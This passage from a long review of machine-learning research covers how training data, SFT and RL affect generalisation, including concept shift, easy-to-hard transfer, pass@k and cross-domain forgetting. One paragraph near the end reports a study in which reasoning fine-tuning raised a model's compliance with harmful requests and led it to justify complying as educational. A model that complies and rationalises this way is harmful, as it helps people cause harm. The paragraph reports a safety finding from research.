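The older weights usually transferred better, which suggests that changes made to raise ImageNet accuracy hurt performance elsewhere. But the two sets of weights came from different training recipes, and the comparison can't show which change was responsible. The type of novelty also matters. When Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures of the original classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

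### When more data makes predictions worse

In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn work out exactly when learning more from one source harms predictions on another. In concept shift, the inputs look the same but their relationship to the label changes. The paper studies ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to data while penalising large coefficients.

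Suppose, for example, that a ridge regression model has one input, and that the output rises by 10 for each unit of input in the training data but by only 4 in the test data. With no training data, the model predicts zero, so its squared error at an input of 1 is 4² = 16. With unlimited training data, it learns the slope of 10 and its squared error rises to (10 − 4)² = 36. If the test slope were 6, the squared error would instead fall from 36 to 16. The two errors are equal when the test slope is 5, half the training slope.

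With many inputs, let β be the list of true coefficients in training and β̃ the list at test time. Let κ be the length of β̃ divided by the length of β, and θ the angle between them. When all inputs have equal variance, the squared error is

- κ²‖β‖² with no data
- (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)‖β‖² with unlimited data.

The second limit is smaller exactly when κ cos θ > 1/2. Nguyen and colleagues show that, if the penalty is set to the best value for the training distribution, the error either only falls or only rises between these two limits as data increases. More data therefore always reduces the error when κ cos θ > 1/2 and always increases it when κ cos θ < 1/2, whatever the noise level. For example, if the coefficients change direction but keep their size, more data increases the error once the angle θ exceeds 60 degrees.

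Crossing this sharp boundary does not cause a sudden failure, because the difference between the two errors, (1 − 2κ cos θ)‖β‖², passes smoothly through zero. Just beyond the boundary, the error with unlimited data is only slightly higher than with no data. The result therefore supports premise 1 under strong concept shift, but not the claim that performance collapses abruptly.

When some inputs vary much more than others, the model learns the high-variance inputs first. If only the low-variance inputs change meaning, more training data can reduce the error at first and increase it later, once the model has learned to rely on them. If the high-variance inputs change instead, more training data can increase the error at first and then reduce it.

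Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern outside ridge regression. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. When the final question followed a rule different enough from the one in the examples, more examples made the transformer's answer worse. Simple classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing also did worse with more training data when the researchers scrambled most of the features in the test images.

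The theory isolates a cause more cleanly than the X-ray or Go experiments because it varies only the amount of data. But it measures training by the number of examples, not the number of passes over them, and it starts from an untrained model that predicts zero. A pretrained language model already has useful knowledge, so we cannot assume that the value of one half applies to fine-tuning.

### Word problems and real work

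Language models can also do well on hard tests and fail on an easy question. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) uses a short puzzle called the Alice in Wonderland problem. The basic form states how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister.

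Most of the leading models tested scored very differently on versions of the same problem with the same structure and difficulty, which shows that they are brittle. Many scored close to zero despite high marks on standard benchmarks, and the ordinary language models gave wrong answers with great confidence. Results on similar control problems ruled out difficulty reading the sentences or numbers as the cause.

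Nezhurina et al. suggest that benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, which would raise scores without improving general ability. Such leakage would be a form of narrow optimisation, but it would only explain the inflated benchmark scores. It wouldn't show that training had damaged an existing skill. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini did clearly better than ordinary language models, so their extra training doesn't appear to have caused the weakness, though their scores still varied a lot between versions of the problem. These models are old by the standards of late 2026.

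Newer systems still show a gap between performance on benchmarks and on other tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) compared models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. All six models tested fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task.

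The tasks are few and varied. An earlier round in October had 11, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two companies' previous models tied at 65% in that round. They give three reasons why benchmark scores can diverge from performance on real work. Benchmarks often measure progress over earlier AI systems instead of comparing AI with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. The third reason, and the only one that is narrow optimisation, is that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks.

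Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Rankings can also change with a different set of work tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its weakness in software engineering. The 17-point gap at Epoch may therefore be due as much to the choice of tasks as to how OpenAI trained its model.

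## Training on easy problems and testing on harder ones

Researchers test whether a complexity threshold marks the edge of a model's training data by choosing both the training and test problems themselves.

Many of these experiments build on an idea from *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Dziri, Lu and colleagues studied multi-step tasks such as multiplying long numbers. They proposed that language models solve such tasks by matching parts of a problem to sub-problems from training, without learning a general procedure. Such a model would do well when the parts are familiar but fail on larger problems where they are not.

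### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the question in competition-style mathematics. Its 40 templates generate problems in six areas, from arithmetic to geometry, each with its own measure of complexity. The templates let the researchers separate three kinds of generalisation.

| Kind | Example of training | Example of test |
|---|---|---|
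| Exploratory (harder instances) | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a dodecagon |
| Compositional (combined skills) | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers, and separately find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative (a new way of thinking) | Solve a cubic equation by testing possible fractions | Solve a fifth-degree equation that needs a clever substitution |

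In each experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with RL on about 1,000 problems. For the exploratory tests, they trained it on complexity levels 1 and 2 and tested it on level 3. On logic puzzles, the model started at 30% accuracy and gained 61 percentage points at the trained levels and 53 at the harder one. On geometry, it started below 15% and gained 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 at the harder one.

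The gains levelled off on the hardest problems. For greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%, but training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 unchanged at 3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that RL alone may be unable to push a model past its original limits at that level. The model failed to improve on level 5 but did not get worse, and because its accuracy was already close to zero before training, the result cannot show a sharp drop at the edge of the training range.

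Larger reasoning models' accuracy also fell towards zero as OMEGA problems got harder, and accumulated arithmetic errors were not the only reason. Sun and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix rank questions, calculation fell from about 65% of the working at difficulty level 1 to below 40% at level 7, while guesses about the answer took up more of the text. The calculations were more accurate at the higher levels.

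Combined skills improved much less than separate ones. RL raised accuracy on rotating polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but accuracy on problems that combined two skills mostly rose by about 6 points or less. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. Some of the separate skills were still weak after training, however. Accuracy on pattern matching reached only 22%, so a model could fail combined problems involving it because of weak pattern matching rather than difficulty combining skills. The two most successful pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one reduced the gain.

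RL barely improved accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy, often leaving it at 0%. In one setting accuracy rose by 10 points, but only because the familiar method still worked on some of the easier test problems. In another setting, which involved matrix rank, RL raised accuracy on conventional problems by 56 points but lowered it on unconventional ones from 70% to about 40%. This is direct evidence for premise 1, because the model lost an ability it had before RL. However, the evidence comes from a single setting, and there was no comparison copy of the model trained for equally long on varied problems.

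Models do better on new combinations when their training includes many other combinations. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) used four language tests in which every part of a test question appears in training but the combination does not. One of them, CFQ, asks models to turn questions about films and people into database queries. On the split where training and test combinations differ most, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 77% after SFT and 81% after further RL with a simple right-or-wrong reward. The CFQ training set has almost 96,000 questions combining parts in various ways, whereas OMEGA's training problems never combined the two skills under test.

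Fu and Liu also found support for the idea that models match familiar pieces. The SFT models' wrong answers contained more of the three-item sequences common in training than the RL models' wrong answers did.

### Transfer in both directions

Outside OMEGA, training on harder problems does not reliably help with easier ones either. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the published results of more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks. From these they estimated the difficulty of each question with the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

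P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the ability of the language model and β is the difficulty of the question. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is a full unit more able has a 73% chance.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten bins of equal size, from easiest to hardest. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model on one bin, then tested it on the other nine. They did this for every bin with seven Qwen and Llama models. The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance in both directions, and scores sometimes fell below their level before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training on the easiest questions helped with slightly harder ones, but performance dropped quickly from the middle of the difficulty range onward. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on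 the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones.

On the MATH benchmark, a question's estimated difficulty was almost uncorrelated with the number of reasoning steps it needs (−0.08), so the study provides little evidence about complexity thresholds. Some bins were also small. The smallest benchmark has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin, so a change of five percentage points in one bin is only about four questions.

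The training method may also explain some of the losses. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on ordinary question-and-answer pairs from MATH, and its score on MATH's own test set fell from 69% to 24%. RL on the same training set instead raised the score to 74%. SFT can therefore lower a model's score even without a difficulty gap between training and test problems, although this would not explain why Kordi and colleagues saw results worsen as the gap widened.

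Chen and colleagues used RL to train five copies of a model, each on a different one of the five difficulty levels of MATH. The copies trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. This difference was not visible in the copies' average scores across all five levels, which were almost the same.

In *Chart-RL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that training on hard problems worked better when they trained a small model to answer questions about charts. RL on 6,200 easy questions slightly lowered the model's test scores, while RL on 448 hard ones raised its accuracy from 35% to 41% on a test that requires combining information from several charts. But the easy and hard questions came from different datasets, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

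Easy problems can still be essential. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that models trained without simple examples failed entirely to generalise to complex ones, even when the amount of training and the number of complexity levels stayed the same. The disagreement likely arises because RL needs some successes to reward. A model that already solves most of MATH learns little from its easiest problems, but a model that cannot yet do a task at all may have to start with easy examples.

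### The same problem in another form

A problem can become unfamiliar without becoming harder. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems, such as finding the shortest time to prepare a dish when some steps can run in parallel and others have to wait. The answer is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Each problem appears in three forms that can be solved with the same calculation: ordinary text, a graph with a list of links, and Python code with its input.

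Lin and colleagues used three kinds of SFT and one kind of RL to train models on one form of problem, then tested them on every form. Accuracy rose on the trained form but often collapsed on the others. A small Qwen model trained only on graphs simply added up the times of all the steps when given a problem in ordinary text. RL gave the best results on the trained form, but much of its advantage disappeared when the form changed.

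In this task, changing the form of the problems hindered transfer more than making them harder did. Training on easy problems was enough to improve results on harder ones in the same form, but training on a mixture of data worked better for transfer to a new form.

The order of training also mattered. The Qwen model solved 78% of the text problems after 40 steps of RL on graphs followed by 40 on text, compared with 70% after 80 steps on text alone. It solved only 43% when the order was reversed. A separate run reached 54% after 40 steps on text, so the later training on graphs probably lowered the model's accuracy by about 11 points on a form it had already learned.

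### Whether RL adds new abilities

RL might extend what a model can do, or it might only make the model more likely to produce solutions that were already within its reach. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

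1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@64, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, is 96%. If RL makes the model always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest, both figures become 60%, so training has raised pass@1 but lowered pass@64.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues argued that real training runs resemble this example. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), they found across several algorithms, model families and subjects that RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. They concluded that RL mostly makes existing solutions more likely. Verma reports a small example in which RL raised a Qwen3 model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its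 pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. These pass@64 figures are consistent with solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

The usual training method offers a reason for this pattern. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 0.1% chance of success and eight answers per group, fewer than one group in 100 contains a correct answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* goes further and argues that ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already has.

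Some evidence on new combinations fits this view. On SCAN, which tests whether models can translate commands into actions, Fu and Liu's Llama model solved 11% of the longer commands after SFT and 19% after RL with one attempt per command. With ten attempts, both versions solved about 24%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RL changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

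A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. If RL later makes it solve that problem reliably, whether this counts as a new ability depends on how low a success rate the tester treats as zero. Counting only final answers can also overstate the base model's ability, because with enough attempts it may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that studies which also assess the reasoning report more favourable results for RL.

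The choice of training problems also affects the result. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model never solved became solvable during ordinary RL. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's, but training on problems the model already solved more often could lower it. A fall in pass@256 can therefore result from too much training on easy problems, even while the model learns to solve new ones.

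The effect of RL also depends on earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first gone through SFT on solutions to the same questions, RL mainly raised pass@1. The balance can also shift within a single run. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RL to a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising.

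For agents that use software tools, the pattern can reverse. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found one category of tasks on which the base agent led by 36% to 34% with one attempt, but the RL-trained agent led by 4 points with 64 attempts.

In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) compared RL with searching through many of the base model's answers. The task was to write a program that selects items under strict rules, where an item's value depends on which others are chosen. They measured the gap between each program's result and the best result from any method. The average gap was 28.7% for the best of 64 base-model programs on each problem, and 5.0% for a single program from the RL-trained model. They then searched 191,699 different base-model programs for one that worked well on all the problems, and the best still left a gap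 of 24%.

Many of the base model's programs attempted simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. A common bug was to compare each new solution with the best one so far instead of the current one, which left the search stuck. The RL-trained model wrote the comparison correctly. One of its programs, reused unchanged on the whole test set, left a gap of only about 4%.

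This is good evidence that RL can assemble a working method that the base model almost never produces. The reward gave the model some help by penalising programs that merely sorted the items by value. Without that penalty and other hints about program structure, the gap was 34.7%. The test problems also came from the same benchmark as the training problems, so the experiment does not show that the method works on harder ones.

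Together, the replies make it hard to argue that RL can only sharpen existing abilities. They do not refute the narrower finding that RL can reduce the variety of a model's answers, and therefore the number of problems it can solve when given many attempts.

### How accuracy falls beyond the training range

The clearest measurements at the edge of the training range come from *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small Qwen model to solve a 2×2 Rubik's Cube. Tiny neural networks learned the puzzle by trial and error. The language model then learned to imitate their solutions, and RL improved it further. The table gives the language model's success rate by the number of rotations used to scramble the cube. The scores at the trained level come from the main experiment with the same base model.

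| Rotations in training | 1 rotation | 2 rotations | 3 rotations | 4 rotations | 5 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 31% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | – | 96% | 43% | 35% | 19% |
| 3 | – | – | 90% | 58% | 45% |

Wang and colleagues present this as successful generalisation, and the model did keep a useful part of its skill, since before training it solved only 4% of three-rotation scrambles. But accuracy fell most with the first rotation beyond the training range, then declined more slowly without reaching zero. Compounding errors cannot easily explain that first drop. If a 90% success rate at three rotations reflected a constant error rate per rotation, the model should have solved 87% at four and 84% at five.

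The drop also shrank as the training scrambles got longer, from 67 points to 53 and then 32. There are at most 18 ways to scramble a cube with one rotation (six faces with three possible turns each), so a model can memorise them all. Longer scrambles are harder to memorise because there are many more of them, which may be why the model learned a more general method when trained on them.

The loss of performance on harder problems can depend heavily on the training method and the type of puzzle. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained models to generate videos of a path through a maze, using only easy mazes. On regular mazes, the RL-trained model's precision fell from 97% on easy ones to 57% on hard ones, while the SFT-trained model's fell from 40% to 6%. On hard three-dimensional mazes, the RL-trained model still reached 96%. Because these figures compare only easy and hard mazes, they don't show whether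 the loss was sudden.

Other studies found a more gradual decline. In Fu and Liu's tests on SCAN, accuracy fell as the required output grew longer, and RL helped most at lengths just beyond those in training. Kordi and colleagues found that transfer declined over several difficulty bins, though more quickly on MMLU-Pro. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) also reports that transfer declined as problems became less similar to the training problems, but RL continued to outperform SFT on the more similar ones.

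OMEGA does not establish whether accuracy drops sharply or gradually as problems get harder, because models lost little accuracy on its logic puzzles one level beyond training and scored near zero on its hardest arithmetic from the start. Lin and colleagues found large losses between forms of the same problem, but a change from graphs to text has no intermediate steps, so the rate of decline can't be measured.

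A complexity threshold can lie well beyond the training data. The proof models in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* lasted to about three times their training depth, whereas the Rubik's Cube model lost a third of its success rate one rotation past its training range. Training coverage clearly affects how far a model's skill extends, but the distance varies greatly from task to task.

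## Fine-tuning on one subject and testing on others

Training a model on one task may also damage abilities that the task does not use. Many researchers think this risk depends on the training method. The best-known statement of this view is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which argues that SFT tends to make a model memorise its training data, while RL teaches it rules that it can use in new situations. Later experiments found exceptions to both claims.

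### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards, using each once, to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed instructions through real city streets. It answered with compass directions such as "north" during training, and with relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

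All runs started from the same version of Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already gone through some SFT on the task. The researchers then trained it further with either SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows results under the changed rules, measured as the share of games solved for the card game and the share of correct single steps for navigation.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
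|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL also did better when only the appearance changed. After training on routes in New York, the model's success rate in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

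RL's gains in the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. RL raised the model's score on the text version by about half a point with one attempt per game and by six points with ten attempts. RL also needed some SFT first. Without it, the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score, and every RL run failed. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the old card values even after RL.

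The navigation score of 1.3% is lower than random guessing among a handful of directions would produce. The model probably still knew the way but kept answering in compass directions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this idea with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told them to use numbers, letters or symbols instead. A Qwen model chose well 98% of the time with the original words and never with the new ones. But when the researchers asked for numbers and secretly accepted the old words, it scored 93%. SFT had taught the model to ignore an instruction that never changed during training, but had left its skill at the puzzle largely intact.

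The remedy was to vary the instruction by using four random words for the directions in each training example. Trained this way, the Qwen model scored between 84% and 92% with the new labels. An RL-trained version scored between 55% and 76%.

Varied instructions barely helped when Lin, Sang and colleagues repeated Chu's card test with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. The Qwen model scored 6% after ordinary SFT and 7% after SFT with varied card values. Numbers above 10 had never appeared in training. Adding written reasoning to the training answers raised accuracy to 86%, and combining it with varied card values raised it to 89%, compared with 80% for RL. The result shows that imitation can pass on a general method, but the written reasoning came from another model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same game, so RL had helped to produce the method.

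### Why RL might disturb a model less

One proposed explanation is that RL keeps a model closer to its starting point than SFT does. SFT can train a model on answers it would almost never have produced itself. RL uses the model's own answers, so it mostly strengthens things the model already does at least occasionally.

KL divergence measures how far the model has moved. For a single prompt it is

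KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, and the sum covers all possible answers. If training changes nothing, the KL divergence is zero.

If a model gets a question right 25% of the time, the smallest change that makes it always right is to remove the wrong answers and multiply the probability of every right one by four. This gives a KL divergence of log 4, or 1.4. If SFT instead trains the model to always give one particular right answer that originally had a one-in-a-million probability, the KL divergence is log 1,000,000, or 13.8. Both models now answer correctly, but the second has moved much further from the original. These are extreme cases, since RL may not find the smallest change and SFT rarely ends in perfect memorisation.

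Lin, Sang and colleagues cite two groups that observed the difference in practice. Huan and colleagues found that models trained on mathematics with RL stayed closer to the base model than those trained with SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL did and shifted the model's outputs more. Lin, Sang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by adding a penalty to SFT for moving away from the base model. The penalty helped models handle changed instructions, but less than varying the training prompts did, so distance from the base model is probably only part of the explanation.

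Fine-tuning can also distort what a network learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting pretrained image classifiers. One adjusts all the weights, and the other freezes the network and trains only a new final layer. Across ten datasets, adjusting all the weights was about 2 percentage points more accurate in-distribution but about 7 points less accurate out-of-distribution.

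A small linear network shows how this happens. The network turns an input x into features Bx, and a final layer v turns the features into a prediction v·Bx. If the correct output is y, a training step on the squared error changes B in proportion to

(y − v·Bx) v xᵀ.

This step changes the features of inputs that resemble x, but not those of inputs orthogonal to x. The final layer adapts to the changed features, so its predictions may get worse on unfamiliar inputs, whose features have stayed the same. A randomly initialised final layer makes large errors at first, which cause large changes to B. Kumar and colleagues got better results on both familiar and unfamiliar data by training the final layer first and then the whole network. Language models usually start SFT with their pretrained final layer, so this problem may be milder for them.

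In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for related differences inside language models. They trained one copy of each of two Qwen models with SFT and another with RL, using the same dataset. Both methods greatly improved the models' performance in mathematics. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78% to 30% after SFT but only to 76% after RL.

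The group then described the internal activity of the base, SFT and RL models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared how much each feature contributed to each model's activity. Most features contributed about equally to the base and trained models. SFT quickly added many specialised features that then changed little, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

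To find out which features helped RL on other tasks, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept only the features that became more active on such questions in every task. Switching these features off made the RL model worse at a range of tasks, and strengthening them in the base model made it better, even on tasks that the group had not used to find them. This is good evidence that the features cause some of RL's wider gains. It is weaker evidence about why SFT did harm, because the researchers chose the features using questions that RL had helped the model answer.

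### A dip that longer training reverses

SFT on one subject can also improve performance on others if training lasts long enough. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They used 20,480 problems with long workings written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only workings that reached the right answer. The model was trained for eight passes over the data, or 640 steps. The table gives average scores over three runs.

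| Test | Before | 20 steps | 80 steps (one pass) | 640 steps (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

The effect of training on mathematics depended on when the model was tested. After 20 steps, it was much worse at other tasks. After one pass through the data, it still followed instructions less well than before training, but by the end it was better on all four tests.

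The early losses were abrupt. Coding accuracy was still 38% after ten steps, then fell by more than 20 points over the next ten. Longer answers may explain the drop. Over those ten steps, the average coding answer grew from about 900 tokens to 14,700. On a test of broad knowledge, answers averaged 27,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many probably ended before reaching a conclusion. The model seems to have learned to match the length of the training examples before it learned to make use of the extra length. Later in training, its answers became shorter and more accurate.

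The dip and recovery also appeared when Ren and colleagues used workings from DeepSeek-R1 or trained on code instead of mathematics. A model from IBM showed the same pattern clearly, while Google's Gemma 3 improved by the end but less steadily.

Despite the risk of memorisation, training repeatedly on a small set of problems led to a higher science score than training once on a larger set. With 640 steps in each run, eight passes over 2,500 problems led to a score of 60%, while one pass over 20,000 problems led to 47%.

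### Four schedules of rising intensity

To find out when SFT does lasting damage, Ren and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with four schedules. These differed in the number of passes and the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights. In the two milder schedules, the learning rate gradually fell towards zero. In the third, it stayed constant after a short warm-up, and in the fourth it was constant and twice as high. The table shows the final scores, each from a single run.

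| Schedule | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 8 passes, falling rate | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 16 passes, falling rate | 68.7% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| 16 passes, constant rate | 64.7% | 54.7% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| 16 passes, constant double rate | 37.0% | 30.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

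Doubling the number of passes over the training data did little harm as long as the learning rate fell during training. With a constant rate, the model ended slightly worse at following instructions than before training. Only the harshest schedule caused broad losses, including in mathematics, the subject of the training. The competition mathematics score fell from a peak of 57% to 37%, still far above the base model's, while the coding and instruction-following scores ended well below the base model's.

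Performance on mathematics fell too, so specialisation alone does not explain the loss. Such aggressive training might have damaged the model whatever subject it was trained on. The experiment did not include a run on varied data with the same schedule, which would have tested this. It also did not include a run that gradually lowered the high learning rate, so the high rate might do less harm when it is combined with a gradual decrease.

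The losses built up over most of the run. Under the harshest schedule, coding accuracy was 51% after four passes, 47% after eight, 32% after twelve and 31% after sixteen. Science accuracy was more erratic, falling from 55% to 42% between the tenth and twelfth passes and then rising to 57% by the fourteenth. The average science answer more than doubled in length during the fall and shrank again during the recovery, much as in the early dip. A tester who checked only the tenth and twelfth passes might have mistaken this temporary drop for a sudden and permanent collapse.

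### Training data, model strength and safety

Training on the same mathematics questions can help or harm a model, depending on the answers paired with them. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on short human solutions of mixed quality, some with missing steps. Its coding accuracy fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, its instruction following from 64% to 53%, and even its MATH500 score dropped by three points. When they instead trained it on Qwen3-32B's final solutions, without the long workings, it improved on all three. They attribute the difference to data quality. But Qwen3-32B's solutions may also be easier for another Qwen model to learn from because they resemble its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality.

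Even a toy task could help if its examples contained useful reasoning. The group trained the model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number with simple arithmetic, using worked solutions that included many failed attempts and checks. The model's MATH500 score rose to 91.5% and its science score to 53%, but it became slightly worse at following instructions.

Weaker models benefited less. After the mathematics training, the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 improved from 15% to 38% on science, but the 1.7-billion-weight version fell from 14% to 9%. The smaller model also lost a little in mathematics and coding, though it gained 12 points on a test of broad knowledge. Its coding answers still averaged about 29,000 tokens at the end of training, which suggests that it never got past the stage of writing long answers that achieved little. InternLM2.5-20B has more weights than the largest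 Qwen model in the study but scores lower in mathematics, and training on Countdown barely improved its mathematics. Ability before training therefore seems to matter more than size.

The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Of 300 such requests, Qwen3-14B-Base complied fully with 20% before training and 54% afterwards. Training on the same questions and solutions without the long workings raised the rate only to 23%. After training with workings, the model often gave reasons for complying, such as that the request had an educational purpose. An automatic detector found reasoning of this kind in 67% of its answers, compared with 6% before training. The starting model had no instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how much safety a finished commercial assistant would lose.

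### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

Many comparisons between SFT and RL use the same questions for both, but RL generates several answers to each question while SFT often trains on only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other tasks, including science, planning and Chinese-language exams.

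With RL, the model's average score in mathematics rose from 42.7 to 50.9, and its average on the other tasks rose from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per question gave similar results in mathematics but a smaller gain on the other tasks. The group then used larger SFT datasets.

| SFT training data | Number of answers | Performance on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per question | About 15,000 | Clearly below RL |
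| As many correct answers as RL produced | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| As many answers as RL produced, right or wrong | About 138,000 | About equal to RL |

SFT therefore matched RL only when the data included about 98,000 wrong answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that these wrong answers still contain useful steps. They also found that larger datasets covered more of the rare solution methods, and that the trained models used those methods more often on other tasks.

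SFT even overtook RL when 90% of the 138,000 answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. This suggests that imitation can generalise, but the method still needs RL to train the model that supplies most of the answers. In smaller datasets, answers from the RL-trained model, which started from the same base model as the SFT model, led to better results on other tasks than answers from Qwen3-14B. This fits the idea that a model loses less when it learns from text similar to its own.

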